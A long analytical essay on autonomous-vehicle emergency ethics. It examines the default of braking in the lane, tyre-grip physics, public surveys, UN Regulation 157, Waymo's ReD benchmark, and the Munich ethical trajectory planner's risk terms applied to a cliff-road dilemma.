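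The industry has continued to resist the rule. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the Alliance challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says 2025 models still have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group also pointed out that the same department is trying to speed up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

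The proposal isn't final. NHTSA is asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, so it is still collecting evidence on F for braking, the most common emergency manoeuvre. There is even less evidence on F for deliberately driving off a road, which no carmaker tests on the public.

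## Braking in the lane as the default

Designers can give the planner a default manoeuvre for emergencies, usually braking as hard as possible in the lane, and remove drastic options such as deliberately driving off the road. They then don't need to know how much harm it does to drive off the road needlessly. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that the answer to trolley-style puzzles is almost always to "slam on the brakes". Davnall repeats the remark and develops it into an argument.

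Davnall claims that braking in a straight line is always the least risky choice for a car in good repair that can't stop before hitting something and would hit something else if it swerved. The claim covers any two objects, as long as neither is a vehicle on the road.

### One budget of grip

The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily still, so it grips through static friction, the friction between surfaces that aren't sliding over each other. If the tyre needs more force than static friction can supply, it starts to slide, and sliding friction is usually weaker. Davnall compares the maximum grip to a budget shared by braking and steering, since only the tyres can change the car's motion. A car that swerves must therefore brake less or risk a skid.

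Davnall describes the two forces as simply adding up, which exaggerates the conflict. They act at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras' theorem:

(braking)² + (steering)² ≤ (total grip)²

Steering with 60% of the grip leaves 80% for braking, not 40%.

A car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road, with tyres that can provide 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction, needs 17.4 metres to stop. If a person is 13 metres ahead when the brakes take hold, the car can't avoid a collision by braking. A car that starts at speed v and brakes at rate b over a distance d is then travelling at √(v² − 2bd).

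| Grip used for steering | Grip left for braking | Speed after 13 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30 km/h |
| 60% | 80% | 38 km/h |
| 80% | 60% | 45 km/h |
| 100% | None | 60 km/h |

Each of the three swerves would move an idealised car about two metres sideways, enough to miss someone standing in the middle of the lane. But the car would hit anyone standing equally far ahead in its new path at 38 km/h or more, whereas braking in the lane would mean hitting the person ahead at 30 km/h.

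Those differences matter because the risk of death rises steeply with impact speed. Davnall cites Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander's finding that a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h, and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30. Interpolating between their figures gives a risk at 38 km/h roughly double that at 30, and a risk at 45 more than triple.

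A skid adds further dangers. A sliding car is harder for other people to dodge, and if it spins, it may hit something side-on. Cars protect their occupants best in frontal crashes, where the crumple zone absorbs energy, and sloping bonnets are meant to lift pedestrians and roll them out of the way. Davnall takes these figures for drivers from a study by D. C. Richards:

| Speed of impact | Risk of death, frontal | Risk of death, side |
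|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 3% | 25% |
| 40 mph | 17% | 85% |

This is good evidence against swerving from one person towards another, but it doesn't show that the objects are irrelevant. If swerving doubles the risk of death for whoever the car hits, it still causes fewer expected deaths when three people are ahead and one is to the side. The same is true when one person is ahead and there is less than a 50% chance that anyone is to the side, provided the car doesn't skid. Tyre physics alone therefore can't rule out these swerves.

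### What the car can't know about the side of the road

Davnall also claims that a swerve is justified only if one collision would do much less harm than the other and the car can detect the difference. Many philosophical examples don't meet these conditions. One has drunken pedestrians in the road, but no sensor can distinguish drunkenness from illness. To know who people are, every car would have to constantly collect personal data about everyone nearby, since it couldn't look them up quickly enough in an emergency. This would seriously invade people's privacy, and some pedestrians would probably feed the cars false data.

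The number of people is easier to detect, but a car's sensors view a crowd roughly from the side, so they may miss people standing behind others. They also can't easily detect how frail someone is. People also move, so if children run into the road and the car swerves towards the pavement, the children may jump back into its path.

Even an empty verge is hard to assess. Before leaving the road to avoid a pedestrian, the car would have to determine that its tyres would keep their grip and that no bump or ditch hidden in the grass could make it skid or roll. It would also need the height and shape of any kerb. Detailed maps could supply some of this information, but someone would have to update them whenever a pothole formed.

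These points are persuasive when the possible harms are similar in size, but much less so when one is far greater. If the car fails to detect one or two people at the roadside, forty people ahead are still the larger group. Uncertainty about the roadside also matters less if the car has good evidence that it is clear. Davnall establishes a strong presumption against swerving in crowded streets, where there is almost always someone or something to hit.

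On the cliff road, the car has good enough information about what lies to the side, so the default helps mainly by restoring the braking that the case excludes. Leaving the road causes 0.9 expected deaths. Staying causes 0.03 times the number of people the car would kill if the forty people were there. If hard braking would save more than ten of them, staying causes fewer than 0.9 expected deaths, and the calculation no longer recommends driving off the cliff.

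### What the public accepts

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 1,638 participants in total, that tested whether the public shares this preference for braking. In the first, 872 participants read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of an autonomous car. The car can brake hard in its lane and perhaps hit the pedestrian, or swerve while braking hard and perhaps hit a bystander on the pavement. The researchers set the chance of hitting the pedestrian at 20%, 50% or 80%. They told some participants that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that the car couldn't estimate it.

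*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a press summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that more than 85% of participants chose to stay in the lane when they knew the bystander's risk, and about 70% did when they didn't know it. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander. When both risks were 50%, participants still considered staying more acceptable than swerving.

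Of the three known-risk versions, only the one at 80% tests the default against expected harm, because staying in the lane has the lower expected harm at 20% and the two options are equal at 50%. Meder and colleagues found that preferences varied considerably with the probabilities when participants knew them, so the share at 80% was probably lower than the overall figure of 85%. They nevertheless conclude that people see staying and braking as a reasonable default even when it doesn't minimise expected loss.

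A smaller share of people favoured braking when the bystander's risk was unknown, which fits poorly with Davnall's argument about missing information. If people wanted the car to brake because it has too little information about the pavement, more of them should have favoured braking when it had none. Perhaps they assumed the unknown risk was below 50%.

Participants also seem to apply the default more strictly to software than to people. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), which reviews the first experiment, notes that they mostly rated staying in the lane as more moral for a computer-driven car than for a human driver.

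In the second experiment, 766 participants judged the car's choice after the event. If the car had stayed in its lane, whether it hit anyone made no difference to what they thought it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hit, but less than 20% did when there was a collision. This is hindsight bias, since the risks at the moment of choice were the same. Manufacturers still have reason to care about it, because juries and customers will also judge a swerve after they know how it ended. Davnall adds that an emergency stop is easier to defend in court because it follows ordinary road law.

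Other experiments suggest that the preference for staying in the lane is weaker or depends on how many lives are at stake. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, 34 participants leaned towards staying, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had a much stronger preference for saving more lives. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* found that swerving became more acceptable as it saved more people. For self-driving cars, acceptance rose as soon as two lives were at stake against one.

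In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) estimated how many lives it takes to change people's choice between staying in the lane and swerving. They asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes to imagine a rock falling in front of an autonomous car. The car can either carry on and hit the rock, killing its passengers, or swerve left and kill the pedestrians on a crossing in the other lane. Each respondent made ten choices, with up to five passengers and up to five pedestrians.

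| Pedestrians | Choices to carry on | Passengers at which the average respondent would sacrifice one pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% | About four |
| Adults jaywalking | 61% | More than two |
| Children crossing legally | 89% | About six |

When the adults were crossing legally, the average respondent would let three passengers die to spare one pedestrian, but would not let four passengers die. With two pedestrians, the average respondent would again let the four passengers die. So respondents gave the first pedestrian much more weight than a single passenger, but after that they weighed each additional pedestrian roughly the same as one additional passenger. Only 20% of respondents saved the larger number every time they could.

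People seem to want the car to stay in its lane by default, even when that kills its passengers, until swerving would kill about three fewer people. Habla and colleagues compare this to threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule holds until enough is at stake. But their design can't separate a reluctance to swerve from a wish to protect pedestrians, because swerving always killed pedestrians and staying in the lane always killed passengers. On the cliff road, swerving kills the passenger instead, so the threshold might be lower.

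### Where hard braking falls short

Davnall excludes other vehicles from the main argument because an oncoming truck is a much harder case. Even if the car stops, the truck will hit it with great force. When the truck is some way off and the kerb is low, the car may do better to mount the pavement and then stop. On a crowded street, or if the truck's path is unpredictable, there may be nowhere safe to go. Braking first is still sensible, because a slower car can turn more tightly and gives the truck's driver more room to recover.

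Experiments with an oncoming car show how uncertain an evasive manoeuvre can be. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compared a computer model of a driver with people in a simulator at the University of Leeds. It used 64 model runs and 21 or 22 human runs for each of three degrees of intrusion into the driver's lane. The model often changed its plan several times before settling on a manoeuvre, because its predictions of the other car's path were so uncertain. In one example, the model braked and steered left but still crashed.

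The rule changes slightly on bends, where the car has to brake along the lane rather than in a straight line. Braking in a straight line on a mountain bend could send it over the edge, which the default was meant to prevent. Steering uses some of the car's grip, but Davnall argues that this isn't a serious problem, since cars take tight bends slowly and a well-designed car would slow down further where the lane is narrow. The grip formula supports this. A car with 8 m/s² of grip that uses 3 m/s² to follow the bend can still brake at 7.4 m/s².

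Braking is less clearly right when there is traffic behind the car. Davnall imagines a tarpaulin blowing off a vehicle in the next lane while a large truck follows too closely. Hitting the tarpaulin would be better than stopping so hard that the truck hits the car. Rear-end collisions are usually less severe than other crashes, because both vehicles start at similar speeds, but they can still cause serious whiplash. Davnall leans towards braking anyway, since a car that decides which objects are safe to hit will sometimes be wrong. A full stop can also cause harm if it leaves the car in a dangerous place.

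The most important exception is an empty lane. Davnall says that a swerve sharp enough to avoid something within the stopping distance is always extremely risky, but a short calculation shows that this depends on speed. To stop within a distance d, a car needs an average deceleration of v²/2d. To move a distance w sideways over the same stretch without braking, it needs a sideways acceleration of roughly 2wv²/d². The swerve therefore needs less grip than the stop whenever

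d > 4w

When braking can't avoid an obstacle, swerving two metres sideways can do so only if the obstacle is more than eight metres away. A car with 8 m/s² of grip can stop within eight metres from about 40 km/h. Below that speed, a car without room to stop has no room to swerve either, so Davnall is right.

At 100 km/h, by contrast, the car needs 48 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, hard braking ends in a collision at about 41 km/h. Moving two metres sideways over those 40 metres takes only 1.9 m/s², less than a quarter of the available grip. This calculation leaves out the time the steering takes to respond and the need to straighten up afterwards, but there is plenty of grip to spare for both. If the next lane is clearly empty, a car that only brakes in its lane will have a crash that it could easily have avoided by steering.

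The default also applies only in emergencies. Krügel and Uhl (2024) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that "hitting the brakes" can't determine how cars should distribute risk in ordinary driving, for example when deciding how much room to give a cyclist.

### What vehicle rules require

International vehicle rules already contain a version of this default, with an exception that allows steering into an empty lane. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing directions. It defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision, and it then requires an emergency manoeuvre. The system must brake, as hard as the car can if necessary, and may also steer around the hazard where appropriate.

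Steering across a lane marking is subject to much stricter conditions:

- The car must have enough information about what is in front, beside and behind it to judge the danger.
- The manoeuvre must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as avoiding the danger by braking.
- It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably.
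- The car should aim to avoid such a manoeuvre if it could have detected the hazard before the danger became imminent.

The last condition stops a manufacturer from using a swerve to make up for braking too late. The first addresses Davnall's complaint about missing information by requiring the sensors instead of ruling out the swerve. Evasive lane crossing was an open issue in the negotiations before these provisions took effect in January 2023, according to a 2022 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs.

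"At least as safe" as braking is ambiguous. It could mean that the total risk must not rise, in which case a large enough benefit to other people could justify sacrificing someone. Or it could mean that neither the occupants nor other road users may be worse off. A manoeuvre with a 90% chance of killing the occupant would fail the second test, even if it saved a crowd ahead. The wording is also suited to cases where braking would avoid the danger, and gives little guidance when braking would only soften the impact.

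The ban on causing another collision is firmer. It prohibits swerving into one person to save five, even when that would reduce total harm. For an oncoming vehicle in the car's own lane, the regulation only requires strategies to reduce the effects of a possible collision and doesn't specify a manoeuvre.

The newer UN regulation on automated driving, which isn't in force yet, will cover systems that do all the driving. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, these systems will have to respond appropriately to critical situations as well as normal ones. The regulation's standard is a competent and careful driver, so an assessor applying it to an emergency needs some idea of when such a driver would steer instead of braking.

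### How developers model evasive steering

The driver models in Regulation 157's guidance brake but don't steer, so they can't supply the answer. Researchers have recently tried to provide one. In June 2026, Waymo announced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it uses to judge how well its cars avoid crashes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents the underlying research, a collaboration between Waymo and Delft University of Technology. The Leeds simulator comparison comes from an earlier version of the same work.

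ReD simulates a driver who updates their beliefs as a situation develops and then chooses to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo's previous benchmark, NIEON, represents an unimpaired, attentive driver and mainly models when that driver would react. ReD also models what the driver does next, and how a good driver slows down early enough to avoid the conflict altogether. It is a benchmark for assessing cars, not the software that drives them.

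Waymo's published tests suggest that its cars do well against such benchmarks. Scanlon (2026), which first appeared in 2022, reports on 16 simulated conflicts. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the overall risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes the company's wider testing, in which other road users start conflicts that require urgent evasive action. These results concern how often a car avoids harm and don't settle whether it should ever accept a serious risk to its passenger to protect someone else.

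Both the regulation and the leading benchmark, though, treat ordinary evasive steering as something a competent driver sometimes does. Neither supports a rule that the car must always brake in a straight line.

### A shortcut or a constraint

The default could just summarise what expected-harm reasoning usually recommends. Davnall argues this way, counting risks that the dilemmas leave out and finding that they favour braking. Davnall borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city decides whether to build a stadium, knowing that construction carries a small risk of killing a worker. The city is deciding whether to build and how much to spend on safety, not exchanging a life for sport. Similarly, the car is choosing between a controlled manoeuvre and an uncontrolled one, not which person to kill, and the risks are part of the moral question from the beginning.

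If that is the whole justification, the default gives way whenever a full count of the risks favours another manoeuvre. This is desirable when the alternative is a gentle move into an empty lane, but on the cliff road the passenger's protection still depends on that count. Suppose hard braking would reduce the deaths from 40 to 20 if the people were there. How likely their presence must be before the car would leave the road then depends on what kind of default it has.

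| How the default works | The car leaves the road if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|
| Shortcut for minimising expected harm | 4.5% |
| Default that gives way to save three more expected lives | 19.5% |
| Constraint | Never |

The middle row is only an illustration, because its figure comes from the Swedish survey, in which the deaths were certain. But it fits the public's apparent attitude better than the other two rows do. People don't want the car to leave its lane for a slight reduction in harm, but most would accept it if the reduction were large enough.

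Designers can implement the default in software as a constraint or as a penalty. Under a constraint, the planner never generates a path over the edge, so no false alarm or inflated estimate can trigger the manoeuvre. If the planner instead generates the path and adds a large penalty to its score, a high enough estimate of the danger ahead can outweigh the penalty, even if the estimate is wrong.

That is a good reason to leave the path out. Doing so would usually cause very little harm, because cars rarely meet a danger that they can escape only by driving off a cliff. But if the forty people were certainly there, a car with this constraint would brake, stay on the road and kill 20 of them, when leaving the road would have caused 0.9 expected deaths. A designer who accepts that result can't defend it by comparing expected deaths, since braking causes more than 20 times as many.

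## Risk limits and fairness terms inside the planner

A ban on leaving the road protects the passenger even when it is certain that forty people are ahead, which is more protection than most people would want. As softer guards, designers can limit the risk that a path may impose on any one person, and they can add terms to the cost function that penalise an unfair distribution of risk. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* uses both. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp developed it at the Technical University of Munich and published it as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. Applied to the cliff-road case, its fairness terms give erratic results, and its risk limit helps only if designers set it within a certain range.

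### From possible paths to a risk for each road user

At every time step, the Munich planner generates many possible paths. For each path, it calculates the risk to every road user, including its own car, by multiplying the probability p of a collision by the harm H the collision would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A neural network predicts where the other road users will be, as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely position. The planner then calculates p, the chance that the car will collide with one of them. This accounts for uncertainty about where people will go, but not about whether they are there at all, which is what the 3% in the cliff-road case describes. The planner would treat a crowd as certainly present if the perception software reported it, and would ignore it otherwise. Testing the cliff-road case therefore requires entering 3% by hand as the collision probability.

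Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes someone's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A second formula converts this into harm:

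H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury. The constants come from American crash records. One reflects which part of a vehicle is hit, and the planner uses separate sets of constants for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The three researchers deliberately avoided ranking death above a life-limiting injury, and they left out age and gender.

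The harm model also has no input for the number of people in a vehicle, so it counts a bus with forty passengers as one road user, just as it counts a single pedestrian. In Gary Marcus's original dilemma, the bus is a school bus carrying forty children. Even the plain sum of risks would keep the car on the road in that case, because a 3% chance of hitting the bus adds at most 0.03 to the sum, while leaving the road adds 0.9.

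The collision probability changes along the path, so the planner takes the highest value of p × H for each road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels. From lowest to highest, these are paths the car can't physically follow, paths with a collision in the planned course, paths that exceed the risk limit, and valid paths. The planner selects the best path from the highest level that contains any. It compares valid paths on risk, comfort and progress, and paths at the other levels on risk alone. The planner can therefore still choose a path above the risk limit, but only when there are no valid paths.

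### Four ways to count risk

The risk part of the cost function combines four terms:

risk cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ, the terms are:

- **Total risk:** (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- **Inequality:** the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users, divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2
- **Worst harm:** (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1
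- **Responsibility:** r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, with each rᵢ at least 0 and below 1

Total risk is expected harm divided by the number of road users, so by itself it ranks paths as naive harm minimisation would. The inequality term penalises a path that puts most of the risk on one person. The worst-harm term, which the planner's designers derive from the philosopher John Rawls and call "maximin", ignores probability. Because real collision probabilities are usually tiny, this term would outweigh the others if the exponent γ did not shrink it.

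The responsibility term gives less weight to the risk of people who help cause the danger. If a cyclist runs a red light and has an r of 0.3, the planner should count 70% of that cyclist's risk. To assign r, the planner works out the area that each road user can reach physically and legally. The road user is responsible for a possible collision outside that area. The planner also assigns a small r to motor vehicles because of their mass, and to drivers who could have avoided a collision, such as the one behind in a rear-end crash.

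One copy of the preprint repeats the total-risk term where the responsibility term belongs, which would cancel total risk completely. The July 2022 copy of *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* has the right term but a more serious problem. It divides total risk by n but not the responsibility term, so each person's risk has a weight proportional to 1/n − r. With 41 road users, that weight is negative when r exceeds 2.4%, and putting that person in more danger would then improve a trajectory's score. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis on the same planner, points out the danger of a negative weight and removes it by dividing the responsibility term by n as well.

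With that correction, responsibility could decide the cliff-road case. If the forty people should not have been on the road and each had an r above 0.25, their combined risk would count for less than 0.9, and staying would have the lower total risk.

### Choosing the weights

The planner's designers set neither the weights nor the risk limit in the original paper, and they want society to agree on them. For the thesis, Geisslinger used an online survey to try to find the first three weights. Each of the nine questions offered two options, each involving two people, and gave each person's probability and severity of injury. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of an injury of severity 0.6 and left the other unharmed. The second gave one person a 70% chance of an injury of severity 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the worst possible injury. The total risk is the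 same in both options, so the answer shows whether the respondent cares more about equality or about avoiding the worst harm.

After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained. Their answers implied average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 11.7% for equality and 34.7% for worst harm. The three terms could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random, which is a good fit for such a simple model. The averages are less useful, because individual weights varied widely and 80% of the participants were men, mostly in their twenties and from Germany.

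### What 2,000 simulated scenes showed

The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public benchmark for planning software. Some scenes come from recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. Even the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the benchmark solved only 36% to 50% of the scenes they faced. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car, so the researchers couldn't test responsibility, which depends on how people respond to each other.

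In the original paper, the planner with equal weights imposed clearly lower risks on others than a version that minimised only its own car's risk. The harm from actual crashes differed less between the two versions, and was about the same for other road users as a group. The researchers attribute this to the imperfect risk model and the small number of crashes.

Geisslinger's thesis repeats the test with the weights from the survey and runs each principle on its own. Each figure in the table is H summed over all crashes, which is roughly the expected number of serious injuries.

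| What the planner minimises | Own car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

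The combined planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, compared with the selfish version. Minimising total risk alone achieved nearly the same reduction, so most of the benefit came from counting everyone's risk and very little from the two fairness terms. Minimising the worst harm alone was almost as bad as ignoring risk. Minimising inequality alone protected vulnerable people best, but caused far more harm to the car's own occupants.

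The risk limit had a larger effect than the fairness terms. Without a limit, the combined planner caused 15.21 units of harm. A limit of 10⁻³ reduced this to 14.13, 10⁻⁴ to 13.32 and 10⁻⁵ to 12.00, which is 21% less than with no limit. At 10⁻⁶ harm rose again, to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the fixed traffic, in which a car that slows down or stops may be hit by a vehicle that won't brake for it. Part of the benefit probably comes from the switch in the cost function, since a planner that can't meet the limit stops trading safety against speed.

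In one of the thesis's examples, a car on a country road is behind a slow scooter, with trucks approaching in the other lane. Without a risk limit, the car overtakes because the time saved outweighs the risk. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no programmed rule about overtaking. But if the planner looks only one second ahead instead of two, the car may start to overtake before the planner can calculate the danger.

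The code is public, so outside researchers can check these results. Running all 2,000 scenes takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor, according to the code's documentation (TUMFTM, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*). The university announced that road tests on a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow (TUM, 2023).

### The cliff road, term by term

The case now has 41 road users: the occupant and the 40 people who may be ahead. If the car stays, each of the 40 has a risk of 0.03 and the occupant has none. If it leaves, the occupant has a risk of 0.9 and nobody else has any. The table sets all weights to one and omits responsibility.

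| Cost | Stay on the road | Leave the road |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 1.2 / 41 = 0.0293 | 0.9 / 41 = 0.0220 |
| Inequality | 40 × 0.03 / 820 = 0.0015 | 40 × 0.9 / 820 = 0.0439 |
| Sum of these two | 0.031 | 0.066 |

Total risk is still lower if the car drives off the cliff. But leaving the road puts all the risk on one person, and the inequality term penalises that enough to keep the car on the road.

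This protects the passenger less than it seems to. With equal weights on these two terms, N people ahead and a probability q that leaving kills the occupant, the planner prefers to leave the road when

p > 3q / (N + 2)

The break-even probability for forty people is 6.4%, compared with 2.25% under naive harm minimisation. For 400 people it is 0.67%, compared with 0.225%. In effect, the inequality term counts the occupant about three times, and a large enough crowd still outweighs any fixed multiple. With the weights from Geisslinger's survey, equality counts for much less, and the break-even probability for forty people falls to 3.2%. At a probability of 3% the car stays on the road, but the margin of 0.2 percentage points is far smaller than the errors in any real estimate.

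The term is also sensitive to people who have nothing to do with the emergency. Suppose a hundred cyclists are riding on a separate path nearby and are safe whatever the car does. They count as road users, so the number of pairs grows. If the car stays, each of the forty people ahead is now worse off than the occupant and all hundred cyclists. With equal weights on the two terms, the costs become 0.0208 for staying and 0.0191 for leaving, so the car drives over the edge. More than 64 such bystanders are enough to change the outcome, and it's hard to see any moral reason why they should.

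The worst-harm term depends on what the 90% means. If it is the chance of a fatal crash, the worst possible harm is 1 on both paths and the term makes no difference. But H is itself the probability of a serious injury in a crash. Going over a cliff is a certain crash that the occupant has some chance of surviving, so the more natural entry is a collision probability of 100% and a harm of 0.9. The occupant's risk is still 0.9, but the worst harm is now smaller on the path over the cliff:

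- Stay on the road: 0.031 + 1 = 1.031
- Leave the road: 0.066 + 0.9 = 0.966

The car leaves the road again. Because the worst-harm term ignores probability, the car would do so even if the chance of people ahead were one in a million. A larger exponent doesn't help, because it leaves a harm of 1 unchanged but reduces a harm of 0.9 further, which widens the gap in favour of the cliff.

The relative importance of the terms also changes with the number of road users. The occupant's risk of 0.9 adds 0.45 to the average when there are two road users but only 0.022 when there are 41, while the worst-harm term stays the same size. A participant who gives worst harm a modest weight in a question about two people therefore unknowingly gives it an overwhelming weight in a crowd. Geisslinger argues that weights from two-person questions carry over to larger groups because each term's range doesn't depend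 on the number of road users. However, the trade-offs between the terms change even though their ranges stay the same.

### Where the risk limit works

The limit is a better guard in this case because it applies to each person's risk, however large the crowd is. Its effect depends on where designers set it.

| Risk limit | Stay (highest individual risk 0.03) | Leave (highest individual risk 0.9) | Result |
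|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | Allowed | Allowed | Full cost function decides |
| Between 0.03 and 0.9 | Allowed | Over the limit | Car stays |
| Below 0.03 | Over the limit | Over the limit | Risk costs decide |

In the middle range, the planner discards the path over the cliff before it adds up any risks, so it would do the same even if the other path exposed four hundred people to a 3% risk each. Below the range, both paths break the limit, and the planner goes back to comparing risk costs, with all the problems of the previous calculation. Every limit that Geisslinger tested, from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁷, is below the range. The limit that keeps the car from overtaking the scooter is hundreds of thousands of times too strict to protect the car's passenger on the cliff road.

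Within the range, the limit acts much like the probability cut-offs that engineers use for false alarms. If the limit is 0.1 and there is a 9% chance of people ahead, the car stays on the road, even though staying carries 3.6 expected deaths and leaving carries 0.9. With an 11% chance, both paths exceed the limit, and total risk and inequality together then favour the cliff.

A designer could use several limits in turn. If no path met 10⁻⁵, the planner would try 10⁻³, then 0.1, and so on. On the cliff road, only staying would meet the limit of 0.1, so the car would stay. But with enough limits, the planner would always choose the path with the lowest risk to the person most endangered, however many people were at risk. It would put forty people at a 3% risk of death to save one person from a 3.1% risk. A few widely spaced limits avoid most of these cases. Risks of 3% and 3.1% would both miss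 the 10⁻³ limit and meet the 0.1 limit, so the planner would choose between the paths by total expected harm.

The order of the validity levels may offer a further guard, because a planned collision ranks below a path that only exceeds the risk limit. If the software registers a fall from the cliff as a collision, it will keep the car on the road as long as hitting the people ahead is only a possibility. If they were clearly in the way, both paths would contain a planned collision, and the software would then compare costs and leave the road. This would match what most people seem to want at 3% and at 100%, but it depends on how the software treats the edge of the road and how likely a collision must be to count as planned.

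### Do the principles contradict each other?

The published criticism of the planner concerns its ethics more than its arithmetic. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that its principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

The first point applies most clearly to the worst-harm term. Rawls proposed principles for the basic institutions of a society, under which the least advantaged group should do as well as possible over a lifetime. The planner instead applies priority for the worst-off to a single manoeuvre, and to the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. This is a different principle, and it performed poorly in the simulations.

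Geisslinger accepts that the principles conflict and treats this as the reason to combine them, because each one fails alone. Minimizing only total risk can leave one person with a high risk and everyone else with none. A planner that only equalized risk would choose certain, maximal injury for two people over a 10% chance of a slight injury for one of them. A planner that minimized only the worst harm would choose certain injuries of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the worst injury for each person, even though the certain injuries carry a higher total risk.

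The conflicts are also fairly rare in practice. In most of the simulated scenes, an observer could hardly tell the versions of the planner apart. In some, though, the three principles led to paths that were more than ten metres apart after two seconds.

A weighted mix of conflicting principles is reasonable if the weights express how much each principle matters. The strongest form of Kirchmair and Paulo's objection is that the Munich planner's weights don't do this reliably. The same weights can keep a car on the road or send it over a cliff, depending on whether the 90% is counted in the probability or the severity, and on how many cyclists are nearby.

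In their later book on such dilemmas, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, the two critics argue that the public has to decide whom cars should save. They don't conclude that engineers should leave the dilemmas alone. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), a follow-up from the Munich group, suggests settling one part of that decision, the acceptable level of risk, by comparing risks with benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines.

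### Risk from other people's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticize the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the information available to its own car, when two road users in the same encounter can face different risks. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have an excellent view of that driver, who can't see it. Their claim that the planner ignores differences in severity is overstated, because its harm model gives a pedestrian and a car very different values for the same collision.

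Their own planner calculates the average risk to its car and the average risk to other road users, and can minimise either one or the mean of the two. To calculate the second, it has to estimate how well other people can predict the car's next move. Because there are almost no models for this, the researchers tried low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty.

Minimising the mean of the two produced the trade-off described at the start: it slightly raised the car's risk and reduced everyone else's by a larger amount. The car accelerated into a narrow gap in merging traffic when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but otherwise slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind.

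A third version, which considered only the risk to others, did worst overall. It put its own car in much more danger without making other people consistently safer than the balanced version did. At T-junctions, its average distance to the nearest vehicle was 3.6 to 4.0 metres, compared with 4.1 for the selfish planner. A collision involves both parties, so a planner that ignores the risk to its own car gives less weight to avoiding one.

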